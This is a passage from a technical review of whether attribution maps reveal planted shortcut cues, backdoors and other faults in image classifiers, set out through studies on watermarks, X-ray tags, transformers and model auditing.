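$$\text{Attr\%}(F) = \frac{\sum_{i \in F} |s_i|}{\sum_{i=1}^{D} |s_i|}$$

This measure depends heavily on the size of the region, but not on whether the credit is smooth or speckled. Suppose an image has 100 pixels and the region covers 40 of them. A map of random scores that average 0.5 puts about 40 × 0.5 = 20 points inside the region, out of a total of about 100 × 0.5 = 50. Its share is about 40 per cent, the same as the region's share of the image. A share of 40 per cent would be an excellent result for a small tag, but here it is no better than chance.

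The researchers trained 100 standard ResNet-34 networks, each on images of two similar bird species. For each network, they randomly reassigned the labels and added one of their five cues to the images in one class. For networks that passed the accuracy threshold, a correct map should have close to 100 per cent of its attribution in the effective region, whatever that region's size.

None of the five methods tested (gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP) consistently came close to putting all its credit inside the region containing the cue. SHAP did best, with an average of 69 per cent inside the region when the region covered 40 per cent of the image. The rest went to parts of the image that could not have helped the network beat chance. A pixel inside the region got about 3.3 times as much credit as one outside, so the maps do contain information about the cue. But a random map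 would score 40 per cent and a perfect one 100, and SHAP covered less than half the distance between them.

The maps were often better at showing a watermark's presence than its absence. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the networks detect the watermark and default to the other class when they don't detect it. LIME can grey out a watermark and measure what changes, but it can't add one to an image that lacks it. As a result, the map of an image without the watermark may mislead someone about why the network chose its class.

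Another 100 runs varied how visible each cue was without changing its region. The watermark's letters, for example, ranged from 7 to 15 pixels. If visibility explained the difference between tags and blurs, the attribution share should have risen as the cue became easier to see. It rose consistently only for SHAP with the watermark. Making a blur stronger doesn't make maps display it well.

They also compared the maps with the lower limit that the Shapley value sets on the cue's share. This limit falls as the labels become more reliable. SHAP followed this pattern for the watermark, but the gradient did so only for images that contained the watermark. The other cues showed no such trend, even with SHAP, which is supposed to approximate Shapley values. Whether the two species were easy or hard to tell apart also made no clear difference, although easily distinguished birds give a network more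 differences to use.

### Chest X-rays

The most favourable results come from *Right for the Wrong Reason*, in which Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) trained classifiers to detect an enlarged heart on chest X-rays. They used three cues: a hospital tag in the lower left corner, bright vertical lines like those that foreign material in the X-ray machine can cause, and a slanted bar covering the lower part of the image. They added one of these cues to 0, 20, 50, 80 or 100 per cent of the images with an enlarged heart, and to none of the images without one. As the percentage rose, the classifiers' AUC on test images with the same contamination rose to close to 1.

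They compared five post hoc methods on a ResNet50 network: Guided Backprop, Grad-CAM, LIME, SHAP and Gifsplanation, which alters the X-ray to change the diagnosis. They also tested Attri-Net, a classifier designed to be interpretable. It generates a map for each disease, then makes its diagnosis from the maps with a simple formula (logistic regression), so the maps are part of the computation.

Their main measure, confounder sensitivity, is the fraction of the cue's pixels that are among the 10 per cent of pixels with the highest scores:

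$$\text{CS} = \frac{|\,\text{cue pixels} \cap \text{top 10 per cent of the map}\,|}{|\,\text{cue pixels}\,|}$$

A random map scores 0.1 on average. A tag that covers 1 per cent of the image fits into the top 10 per cent and can score 1, but a bar that covers 20 per cent can score at most 0.5. A second measure is the correlation between the maps of an image with and without the cue. Sun and colleagues used only images for which adding the cue changed the diagnosis, at most 100 per test, so the correlation should be low. But two maps of random noise also have a correlation near zero, so a good method has to do well on both measures.

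SHAP and Attri-Net came closest to this ideal. SHAP was extremely good at finding the tag but had trouble with the vertical lines. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the patches it works with, which can completely cover a small tag but not a long thin line. Attri-Net had the best balance across the three cues, and in their examples only it showed the lines in a form people could interpret. Sun and colleagues conclude that both methods are suitable for finding false reliance on a cue, but they published these scores only as graphs, so the exact differences are hard to state.

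Guided Backprop scored about the same whether or not the training images had contained the planted tag, and the researchers count this against the method. The objection has some force, but the choice of test images weakens it. Even for a classifier that never saw the tag in training, the researchers kept only the X-rays for which adding the tag changed the classifier's diagnosis. Because the tag affected those diagnoses, a faithful map should highlight it.

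Zhou and colleagues and Sun and colleagues both found SHAP to be the best post hoc method, but they used the name for two different procedures. Zhou and colleagues used a version that estimates Shapley values from gradients, while Sun and colleagues used one that hides groups of pixels. The gradient-based methods in Sun and colleagues' test did poorly, which fits the 2022 results of Adebayo and colleagues, who tested only methods that use gradients or modify them. Attri-Net can explain only its own diagnoses, so a hospital that already has a trained network would have to replace it to use Attri-Net.

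### Whether the map follows the model

A map might highlight a tag because the network relies on it, or only because the tag stands out. To tell which, researchers can vary how much the network relies on the tag and check whether the map changes too. Zhou and colleagues computed maps at several points during training. As accuracy rose, the network must have relied more on the cue, so the cue's share of attribution should have risen as well. With SHAP, it rose consistently for the watermark, but the trend was weak or noisy in the other cases.

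He, Chen and colleagues (2023) based their evaluation in *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* on such trends. They were dissatisfied with the usual test for networks without a planted cue, which deletes the pixels a map ranks highest and measures how far the class score falls. On two collections of small photographs, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, deleting random pixels lowered the score more than deleting the pixels most methods chose. They attribute this result to the damage that deletion does to the images. A detector for unusual inputs flagged 64 per cent of the damaged images, compared with 10 per cent of the originals, so the score may fall because the picture looks strange rather than because it lost important evidence.

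Their trend tests come in three versions:

- The first plants a white square in 5 per cent of the training images, labels these with a chosen class, and saves the network at intervals during training. It then correlates the network's probability for that class with the share of the square that appears in the top 10 per cent of the map.
- The second keeps the network fixed and reveals the square bit by bit, from 10 to 100 per cent.
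- The third uses no cue and checks whether the maps settle down at the same time as the network's training error.

In one example of the first test, the gradient map reached a correlation of 0.98 and LIME reached 0.61. In an example of the second, Integrated Gradients reached 0.95, but the gradient map got −0.88 because it assigned less importance to the square as more of the square appeared. The methods with the highest average scores over the three tests on CIFAR-10 were Integrated Gradients (0.62), Integrated Gradients combined with SmoothGrad Squared (0.71), and Occlusion (0.71), which slides a blank square over the image and records how the class score changes.

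These tests show whether a map responds to the model, but a correlation doesn't depend on how high the scores are. If the share of the square that a map covers rises linearly from 2 to 10 per cent as the network's probability rises, the correlation is 1, even though the map never covers more than a tenth of the square. A person looking at a single map could therefore miss the cue even when the trend score is high.

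He and colleagues also repeated the birds-and-dogs test with new images, placing aeroplanes on a coast and cats in a bedroom. Their network correctly classified 97 per cent of these images, 90 per cent of empty backgrounds, and 58 per cent of objects without a background. They also swapped the backgrounds, a check that was missing in 2020. The network followed the background in 65 per cent of the swapped images and the object in the rest, so the background was the stronger influence.

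They nevertheless used a mask that gives all the credit to the background. The combination of Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad Squared had an SSIM of 0.81 with this mask, and Integrated Gradients alone had 0.25. He and colleagues think this confirms their trend tests, in which the combined method had also done better for this network. But in their example, Integrated Gradients marked both the sky and the aeroplane, which may be accurate if the network uses both. In an almost identical test in 2020, with the strict mask, Integrated Gradients had the highest score of all 15 methods, 0.70, and SmoothGrad Squared had the lowest. A ranking by SSIM from a single experiment therefore doesn't mean much.

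Another way to test whether a map reflects the network is to add a feature that is as conspicuous as the cue but unrelated to the label. Zhou and colleagues proposed this for images, for example by putting a white border around randomly chosen pictures, but carried it out only on text. They gave beer reviews random labels and changed all the articles in one half of each review to "a" or "the" according to the label. In the other half, they changed all the articles to one of the two words, chosen at random. They then examined the network's attention weights, which control how much each word contributes to its summary of a review and which many people read as explanations. The informative and uninformative articles each made up about 4 per cent of the words. When the informative articles came first, they received 15.9 per cent of the attention on average and the uninformative ones 5.9 per cent.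 When the informative articles came second, they received 12.0 per cent and the uninformative ones 12.6 per cent, so the weights did not distinguish between them.

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, ran a test of this kind on images. They trained networks to tell 4,800 cats from 4,800 dogs in three settings. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80 per cent of the dogs and 20 per cent of the cats. In the second, it appeared on half of each, so it was uninformative. The third had no watermark. The first network clearly learned to use the watermark, since its AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on test images where the watermark was uninformative. The second network's AUC was about 0.89 whether the watermark was informative, uninformative or absent.

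They scored each map by dividing the watermark region's share of the attribution by its share of the image, so a random map scores 1. When the watermark was present, the five methods they tested (Deconvnet, Integrated Gradients, a gradient-based version of SHAP and two versions of LRP) typically scored around 2, whichever network they explained, meaning that pixels under the watermark got about twice the average credit. The presence of the watermark in the test image accounted for 45 to 67 per cent of the variation in the score, while whether the network had learned from informative or uninformative watermarks accounted for only 2 or 3 per cent. The difference between the networks was in the right direction for every method but far too small to help someone looking at a map. A simple edge filter, which doesn't involve a network, also highlighted the watermark.

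The highest scores came from the networks trained without watermarks. These scores are not necessarily wrong, because the networks' AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.87 when half of the test images carried the unfamiliar mark. The networks trained on uninformative watermarks provide stronger evidence of error in the maps. They may still have had to process the watermark to ignore it, but it hardly affected their performance, and the maps assigned it almost as much importance as they assigned to a real shortcut.

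Clark and colleagues then stored the same pictures with high numbers for dark pixels instead of bright ones. The networks performed about as well as before, but Integrated Gradients, SHAP and one version of LRP no longer gave the watermarked area more credit than the same area without a watermark, and mostly gave it less. This matters for other studies because many planted cues, such as white letters and white squares, are bright. Clark and colleagues also tried a diffuse cue, making half of the animal photographs darker and half of the vehicle photographs lighter. The network relied on lightness so heavily that its AUC fell from 0.97 to 0.64 when lightness no longer indicated the class. Yet for every method except Deconvnet, the credit the maps gave to lightness depended on how bright the test image was and barely on what the network had learned.

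This casts doubt on what a high K-SSD for the tag means, since a method could get a high score by highlighting anything bright or sharp. But it doesn't explain all the positive findings. A method that only traced bright shapes could not have produced the steady rise that Zhou and colleagues saw during training, when the watermark stayed the same and only the network changed.

### Transformers and vision-language models

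Nearly all of these results come from convolutional networks, which build up their analysis of an image from small neighbouring areas. Many newer classifiers are vision transformers, which cut the image into patches and use attention to let each patch draw on information from the others. Vision-language models such as CLIP learn to match images with text. Few studies have repeated the known-cue test on either kind of model.

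Several recent studies come close to testing this. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) plants shortcuts of different strengths in pictures of clothing and trains a ResNet18 and a vision transformer on them, but it does so to evaluate a training method that uses explanations to correct the model. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) studies a chest X-ray transformer that relies on annotations in the images. It searches for the parts of the network responsible and does not grade pixel maps. For CLIP, *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) introduces a new kind of map and uses it to show that errors an existing benchmark attributed to backgrounds often had other causes, such as an unusual viewpoint. *From What to How* (2025) looks for false cues among CLIP's internal components. Both CLIP studies deal mainly with correlations the model had already learned, so they have no planted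 cue to check a map against.

The best evidence on whether the older results carry over to transformers comes from a benchmark without a planted cue. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) ran 13 methods on eight trained networks, one convolutional and seven with transformer components, using 1,000 photographs. For each network, they ranked the methods by how often the map's brightest point fell inside a box around the object. The rank correlation between two networks averaged 0.35, and it was 0.17 between the convolutional network and one of the most different transformers. Grad-CAM's brightest point fell inside the box in 98 per cent of images on the convolutional network but only 55 per cent on that transformer, below the 61 per cent expected from a random point. A method that does well in planted-cue tests on a ResNet may therefore do badly on a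 transformer.

The choice of score mattered here too. On one transformer, Grad-CAM's brightest point was always in the box, but only 51 per cent of its total credit fell on the object. Nishankar and colleagues computed this share for six methods, and it never exceeded 60 per cent on any network, compared with 18 per cent for a random map. They regard this as poor localisation, but some of the credit outside the object may be correct, because nobody has established how much these networks rely on the background.

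## Whether maps warn of a cue nobody suspects

In the tests described so far, the testers knew which cue they had planted, chose images that contained it and marked its position in advance. People who recommend attribution maps for finding faults usually have in mind a user who doesn't know what the fault is. Adebayo and colleagues describe an engineer who receives a trained network for grading arthritis from knee X-rays, shortly before a hospital starts using it. The engineer doesn't know that the network relies on a hospital tag.

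The engineer has to inspect maps one image at a time, and can find the fault either by noticing that the map of a tagged X-ray highlights the tag or by noticing something odd in the map of an X-ray without it. Someone who suspected the tag could search for tagged X-rays, but here nobody suspects it, so coming across one is partly luck. If one X-ray in a hundred carries the tag and the engineer inspects 50 at random, there is about a 60 per cent chance that none of them has it. The engineer can then find the fault only if reliance on the tag changes the maps of untagged X-rays in a way they can recognise.

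### Comparing the maps of two models

Adebayo and colleagues measure this by comparing a cue-reliant model $f$ with a normal model $g$. With $M_g$ for the normal model's map and the other symbols as before, they define three scores:

$$\text{CCM} = \text{SSIM}\big(M_f(x),\, M_g(x)\big)$$

$$\text{FAM} = \text{SSIM}\big(M_g(x \oplus c),\, M_f(x \oplus c)\big)$$

$$\text{FAM-GT} = \text{SSIM}\big(M_g(x \oplus c),\, m_c\big)$$

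CCM, the cause-for-concern measure, compares the maps of a normal model and a cue-reliant model on images without the cue. If it is high, the maps are similar, and an inspector would notice nothing unusual about the cue-reliant model. FAM, the false alarm measure, makes the same comparison on images with the cue. If it is high, an inspector who sees a highlighted tag can't tell whether the model relies on it. FAM-GT measures how closely a normal model's map resembles the mask of a tag that the model ignores. High values are bad for all three measures but good for K-SSD, the score for finding a known cue.

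These are the results for the tag, averaged over five models of each type:

| Task | Score | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays | CCM | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| | FAM | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| | FAM-GT | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Knee X-rays | CCM | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.66 |
| | FAM | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
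| | FAM-GT | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Dog breeds | CCM | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.64 |
| | FAM | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| | FAM-GT | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods can conclusively detect reliance on a cue the inspector doesn't know about. FAM is higher than CCM in 11 of the 12 settings, so they infer that when the cue is absent, the maps are more likely to raise a false alarm than to expose a defective model. In their user study, participants who had not been told about the cue did not conclusively reject the cue-reliant models.

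The scores support the claim about false alarms less than they seem to. For dog breeds, the gradient maps of normal models matched the tag mask better (0.76) than those of cue-reliant models did (0.71). This is probably because the mask is black except for a small tag, so any map that is dark nearly everywhere matches most of it, rather than because a network's map highlights a tag more when the network ignores it. FAM also can't distinguish two maps that both highlight the tag from two that both miss it. The claim may well be right, though, because Clark and colleagues scored maps by the share of credit in a region and found that uninformative watermarks got about twice the average credit.

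### Whether a similarity of 0.35 is high or low

A more basic problem with the conclusion about unknown cues is that, with the gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, the maps of cue-reliant models did look different from those of normal models. Seven of the nine CCM values for these methods are between 0.2 and 0.4, which means weak similarity on Adebayo and colleagues' own scale for reading SSIM, and the other two are 0.41 and 0.42. Only Guided Backprop produced the similar maps that the conclusion seems to require. For the blurred background, the CCM of the same three methods was even lower, between 0.22 and 0.38. If a low CCM meant a clear warning, the maps would warn best of the cue that Adebayo and colleagues consider the hardest to detect.

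But a difference between two maps isn't enough to warn of a cue, because networks that start from different random weights end up with different weights, and so different maps, even when they train on the same clean images. To interpret a CCM of 0.35, we need to know how similar the maps of two normal models are. If they typically score 0.8, then 0.35 is far below normal, but if they also score 0.35, the cue has made no visible difference. Adebayo and colleagues trained five normal models, so they could have made this comparison, but they don't report it.

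Two years earlier, Arun, Gaw and colleagues, including Adebayo, had made such a comparison on chest X-rays in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020). They trained two InceptionV3 networks to detect a collapsed lung and two to detect pneumonia, then compared the maps within each pair. The mean SSIM for SmoothGrad was only 0.18 for the collapsed lung and 0.27 for pneumonia. Six of the eight methods scored below 0.5 for the collapsed lung, and four did for pneumonia. Guided Backprop scored below 0.5 for one condition and above it for the other. The most consistent method was XRAI, which scores whole regions instead of single pixels and reached 0.64 for the collapsed lung and 0.84 for pneumonia. Two networks trained on expert-drawn outlines to mark the collapsed lung agreed almost perfectly, at 0.98.

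These figures come from different images and a different network, so they cannot simply be subtracted from the CCM values. They do suggest that ordinary variation between training runs can easily produce a similarity of 0.35. Sigut, Fumero and colleagues (2023), in *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions*, found similar variation in saliency maps for photographs of the eye. They trained 20 networks to diagnose glaucoma, using four architectures with five different training subsets each, and applied nine saliency methods. The maps differed considerably, with only some agreement between networks of the same architecture.

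Adebayo and colleagues are probably right that an inspector would not notice the cue. The two models' maps do look different for most methods, but the inspector has no way to tell whether a difference comes from the cue or from the random starting weights.

### How much comes from the image alone

Variation between training runs makes maps less similar, but both maps also contain outlines from the same X-ray, which raises their similarity and could explain at least part of Guided Backprop's high CCM. One way to check is to score a "map" made without any classifier.

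Jaheen (2026), in *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?*, used such a control in a study of mammograms. The study has no planted cue. It asks whether maps locate cancers less well in dense breasts, where the tissue is white on the image and can hide a tumour. Jaheen applied Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients and occlusion to three types of network and 1,345 images with a cancer that a radiologist had outlined. The main score compares the average credit per pixel inside the outline with the average in the rest of the breast:

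$$\lambda = \log_2 \frac{\text{credit per pixel inside the lesion}}{\text{credit per pixel elsewhere in the breast}}$$

A map that is the same everywhere scores 0, and each additional point, which Jaheen calls a bit, means that the ratio doubles. (The actual formula adds a small correction for maps that give the lesion no credit at all.)

The classifier-free map is the difference between a slightly blurred and a strongly blurred copy of the mammogram $I$, with negative values set to zero:

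$$D(I) = \max\big(0,\; I * g_{1\,\text{mm}} - I * g_{8\,\text{mm}}\big)$$

Here $I * g$ is the image after a Gaussian blur of the given width. The result highlights small spots that are brighter than their surroundings.

| Map | How much lower the score is in dense breasts (bits) |
|---|---|
| Image only, no classifier | 0.44 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.62 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.86 |
| Occlusion | 1.27 |

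An image filter not trained to detect cancer shows a gap about 70 per cent as large as that of Integrated Gradients, half as large as Grad-CAM's and a third as large as occlusion's. After correction for the number of tests, only occlusion had a significantly larger gap than the filter. Cancers in dense breasts stand out less, but without the filter as a control, one might have attributed the whole gap to the explanation methods or the networks.

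The networks also contributed to the gap. When Jaheen replaced their learned weights with random ones, the gap disappeared for both methods tested, Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients. The trained networks may have learned to respond to spots that stand out. Jaheen also filled in the lesion with surrounding tissue and measured how far the score fell, which confirmed that the trained networks relied less on the lesion in dense breasts. Some of the gap in the maps therefore accurately reflects what the networks do.

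The same control would help with a planted cue. A CCM would be much easier to interpret if researchers also reported the similarity between two normal models' maps, and between each model's map and a map made without a classifier. The first would show how low SSIM falls when neither model has a fault, and the second how high it can be merely because the images are the same.

### Training a detector to read the maps

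SSIM also has its own problem, which Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) demonstrated with invented maps in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*. Their example is a network that has to tell hearts from ovals and relies on a vertical stripe. They drew ideal maps, which highlight the stripe (or the place where it should be) for cue-reliant models and the shape for normal ones. They also made a noisy version of these maps and a pure-noise version. Good maps should have a high K-SSD and a low CCM.

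| Invented maps | K-SSD | CCM |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 1.000 | 0.991 |
| Noisy | 0.970 | 0.993 |
| Pure noise | 0.965 | 0.996 |

The pure noise scored 0.965 on K-SSD, which would be an excellent result in the tests on X-rays. Although the noise is useless, its CCM of 0.996 is almost the same as that of the ideal maps.

This seems to contradict Adebayo and colleagues, who found that two images of random noise have an SSIM below 0.00023. The small constants in the SSIM formula may explain both results. For pixel values between 0 and 1, software usually sets $c_2$ to 0.0009. If two unrelated noise maps have the same mean and a variance of $\sigma^2$, their SSIM is about

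$$\frac{c_2}{2\sigma^2 + c_2}$$

The SSIM between two independent noise maps depends on how the maps are scaled. It is 0.005 when their standard deviation is 0.3, but 0.998 when it is 0.001. Adebayo and colleagues' CCM values of 0.3 to 0.4 can't have come from maps with such tiny values, so the example doesn't invalidate them, but an SSIM score still needs a baseline computed with the same scaling.

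Cardozo and colleagues propose to replace the similarity score with a test of whether the maps contain any usable information about the fault. A second classifier, the detector, looks at a single map and guesses whether the model behind it relies on the cue. The procedure is as follows:

1. Set aside 80 per cent of the images for training models, 14 per cent for training the detector and 6 per cent for the final test.
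2. Train 100 cue-reliant and 100 normal models, each from different starting weights.
3. Take 70 models of each type. Repeatedly pick one of them and an image at random, compute the map, and label it with the type of model.
4. Train the detector to predict this label from the map.
5. Compute maps for the remaining 30 models of each type on the final test images, and count how often the detector is right.

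The share of correct guesses is the Explainer Divergence Score, or EDS. A score of 0.5 means the detector does no better than chance. Because the detector has never seen the 60 test models, it can't succeed by memorising the quirks of particular networks. Using many models of each type also provides the baseline that CCM lacks, since any difference the detector uses has to stand out from the variation between training runs.

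The idea comes from information theory. If $P_1$ and $P_0$ are the distributions of maps from cue-reliant and normal models, the detector's average loss in bits is

$$\text{loss} = 1 - D_{\text{JS}}(P_1, P_0) + \text{detector error}$$

The Jensen-Shannon divergence $D_{\text{JS}}$ is 0 if both types of model produce the same maps equally often and 1 if no map could come from both. The last term is never negative, so a poor detector can only underestimate the information in the maps. Cardozo and colleagues found the loss hard to estimate, so they report accuracy instead. An EDS clearly above 0.5 shows that the maps contain information about the fault, but an EDS of 0.5 could mean either that they contain none or that the detector was too weak to find it.

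EDS scores the invented maps as it should, giving pure noise 0.51 and the ideal maps 0.82. The ideal maps don't reach 1 because, when the image has no stripe and belongs to the other class, they are the same for both types of model and the detector has to guess.

Cardozo and colleagues then tested maps from Integrated Gradients on two collections of artificial images. dSprites contains white shapes on black, and 3dshapes contains simple coloured solids in a bare room. The task was to name the shape, and the cue was either a small square in the corner, a vertical stripe, or random noise over the whole picture.

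| Images | Cue | EDS, all test images | EDS, cue's class without the cue | EDS, other classes without the cue | CCM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | Square | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.88 |
| dSprites | Stripe | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| dSprites | Noise | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.61 | 0.88 |
| 3dshapes | Square | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| 3dshapes | Stripe | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| 3dshapes | Noise | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.85 |

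On 3dshapes the CCM is above 0.8, which counts as high similarity, yet the detector could tell the two types of model apart almost every time. It could do so even with images that lacked the cue and belonged to a class that never had it. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in the maps for these images that a person could have used to distinguish the models.

These results refute the idea that maps of ordinary images contain no trace of an unknown cue. They also fit Adebayo and colleagues' finding that people don't notice such a cue. An EDS may understate what a set of maps contains, because the detector classifies only one map at a time. If the detector is right 60 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, a majority vote over 51 maps is right about 93 per cent of the time. However, its errors on maps of the same model are probably correlated, which would make the gain smaller.

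It is much less clear that anyone could use this detector to find a real fault. The shapes are far simpler than X-rays, and EDS varied a lot even between the two simple collections. More importantly, Cardozo and colleagues trained the detector on 70 models that relied on the same cue it later had to detect. Nobody inspecting a hospital's network has such models, because building them requires knowing the cue. In this test, the cue is unknown only in the sense that it may be missing from the picture. A detector for unsuspected cues would have to learn from some cues and then recognise reliance on others.

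The detector may also have picked up a side effect of the cue. A network that can recognise one class by a stripe needs the shapes less, so it may not learn them properly, which could alter its maps for every class. Cardozo and colleagues similarly suggest that a false cue may affect how a network processes unrelated classes. Such a side effect would still be a trace of the fault, but other things that reduce how well a network learns shapes, such as too little training, might leave the same trace. Training more models on images in which the stripe appears equally often in every class would help to show whether this happened.

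### Faulty networks among normal ones

Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, used photographs and a wider range of faults, and they built the comparison between normal models into their score. They trained 12 normal ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with only the random seed differing between them. Against these they set 24 unusual networks of the same architecture:

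- three that had learned from images with heavy random noise, whose accuracy was 40 per cent at most;
- six that had learned from images altered to fool them (adversarial training);
- one that had learned from images with altered textures, so that it relied more on shape;
- six with a backdoor, which means that a small pattern in the image makes the network give a wrong answer;
- four with a planted cue, the number of the correct class printed in the lower right corner of 10, 30, 50 or 100 per cent of the training images;
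- three that had never seen images of one class (backpacks, academic gowns or Welsh springer spaniels);
- one that had learned from photographs with blurred faces.

For a suspect network $f$ and normal networks $g_1, \dots, g_n$, the anomaly score of an image divides the average distance between the suspect's map and the normal maps by the average distance among the normal maps:

$$A(f, x) = \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i d\big(M_f(x), M_{g_i}(x)\big)}{\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j} d\big(M_{g_i}(x), M_{g_j}(x)\big)}$$

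The distance $d$ compares two pictures by how another neural network responds to them, which matches human judgements of similarity better than comparing pixels does. If the suspect network's map is on average 0.30 from the normal maps, and the normal maps are on average 0.25 from one another, the score is 0.30/0.25 = 1.2. Denain and Steinhardt averaged the score over 50 ordinary test photographs and counted a network as detected if its average was higher than the averages of all 12 normal networks.

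The tests covered four attribution methods, including Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Guided Backprop by Grad-CAM. They also covered Caricatures, which are artificial pictures rather than attribution maps and exaggerate what a layer of the network responds to in an image. The table gives the number of networks each method detected.

| Fault | Networks | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backprop | Grad-CAM | Guided Grad-CAM | Caricatures |
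|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, adversarial training or altered textures | 10 | 10 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| Backdoor | 6 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Class number in the corner | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Missing class | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Blurred faces | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All the methods did well on the ten networks in the top row, but most of these networks were also clearly less accurate, so an ordinary test would have exposed them without any map. The methods did much worse on networks whose accuracy on ordinary photographs was nearly normal. No method detected a missing class or the blurred faces, and the methods differed in which backdoors and cues they caught.

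Integrated Gradients detected all four networks with the planted cue, including the one with class numbers on only 10 per cent of its training images. The 50 test photographs did not contain the numbers, but the maps still differed from normal maps by more than normal maps differ from each other. This result also held when Denain and Steinhardt based the distance on two other networks, whereas Guided Backprop then detected one or five backdoored networks instead of four. The Integrated Gradients result is the best evidence on photographs that a cue can measurably change the maps of images that do not contain it.

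But an inspector who had 12 normal networks could use one of them and discard the suspect. In practice, the inspector wouldn't have them, because people who are unaware of a fault don't know to train networks without it. If a hospital retrained its network 12 times on its own X-rays, all 12 would rely on the tag, and the suspect would look normal among them. A high anomaly score also doesn't identify the problem. Adversarial training, which researchers use to make networks more robust, produced high scores too.

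Denain and Steinhardt then tested whether the maps could reveal which images make a faulty network behave abnormally. They computed the anomaly score for 40 ordinary images and 40 that trigger the fault, such as photographs with the backdoor pattern or the class number. They used the AUC to measure how well the score separates the two groups. With so few images, values between 0.4 and 0.6 are indistinguishable from guessing.

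| Fault | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backprop | Grad-CAM | Guided Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | 0.94–0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95–0.99 | 0.96–1.00 |
| Class number on 10 to 50 per cent of training images | 0.77–0.85 | 0.72–0.80 | 0.53–0.55 | 0.51–0.70 |
| Class number on all training images | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Blurred faces | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Missing class | 0.46–0.61 | 0.43–0.69 | 0.58–0.81 | 0.40–0.74 |

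Denain and Steinhardt stress that 54 per cent of their AUCs are close to what guessing would give. That figure includes seven sets of Caricatures, which mostly did badly. Of the 56 results for attribution maps, 36 are above 0.7, the level they regard as acceptable, but 24 of these 36 are for backdoors.

They were surprised that Integrated Gradients scored only 0.42 for the network trained with class numbers on every image. The score may be low because ordinary photographs are abnormal inputs for this network, since they lack the number present in all its training images. Its maps would then be abnormal for both groups of images, and the score couldn't separate them.

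The backdoor results show most clearly why an unknown cue is difficult to detect. Integrated Gradients detected only one of the six backdoored networks from ordinary photographs. When the backdoor pattern was present, its maps changed so much that they separated images with the pattern from those without it almost perfectly. But an inspector who did not suspect a backdoor would probably never open the images with the pattern. Denain and Steinhardt chose those images themselves, which is one reason they describe their tests as easy and put more weight on the failures than on the successes.

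### Maps that highlight an empty corner

With luck, the map of an ordinary image might still highlight the place where the cue usually is, which could alert an inspector. Birchfield (2026), in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, a textbook written largely with an AI model, describes a small experiment in which a map did highlight that place. It uses CIFAR-10 photographs of cats and automobiles, with 300 training images of each. One network learned from the original images, and the other learned from the same images with a white square, 5 pixels wide, in the top left corner of every automobile photograph.

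| Network | Accuracy without the marker | Accuracy with the marker |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without the marker | 86.5% | 83.5% |
| Trained with the marker | 63.0% | 98.0% |

Birchfield then counted how often the brightest point of a map fell within the 25 corner pixels where the marker was placed. For the network trained with the marker, it fell there in 96 per cent of the gradient maps and 100 per cent of the Grad-CAM maps of marked images. On images without the marker, it still fell there in 56 per cent of the gradient maps and 92 per cent of the Grad-CAM maps. A random point would fall in the corner only 2.4 per cent of the time. For the network trained without the marker, neither method's maps ever peaked in the corner, even when the marker was present.

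A map is right to highlight an empty corner here, because the absence of the square is evidence for a cat. Such a highlight could make an inspector suspicious, especially if it recurs from one photograph to the next. The gap between the two methods also suggests that the choice of method matters a good deal when the cue is absent. Birchfield attributes Grad-CAM's advantage to averaging gradients over a whole grid, which smooths out noise in single pixels.

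However, the experiment made this unusually easy, because the marker was always in the same place and on every training image of one class, and there were only two classes. The network learned little else, and its accuracy without the marker was 63 per cent, whereas the networks with the hospital tag also had to learn about bones.

Grad-CAM doesn't always behave this way either. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* describes a similar experiment with sheep and cows, in which every training image of a sheep had a red square in the bottom right corner. Without the square, the network often mistook sheep for cows. For one such sheep, Grad-CAM highlighted mainly the animal and gave no hint of the missing square. The paper treats this as inevitable for any method that looks only at the test image, but Birchfield's result contradicts that. A single example can't show how often Grad-CAM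 fails. The results may differ because the sheep network had already learned from a large collection of photographs before it saw the red squares, while Birchfield's learned from scratch. The class that the map explains could matter too. Grad-CAM keeps only patterns that raise the score of that class, and if the network recognises sheep by the square and calls everything else a cow, an empty corner may contain no pattern that raises the score for "cow".

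## Mislabelled training examples

Unlike a planted cue, a wrong label isn't part of the image, so an attribution map can reveal it only if training on that label changed the network in a way the map shows.

### Flipped labels for birds and dogs

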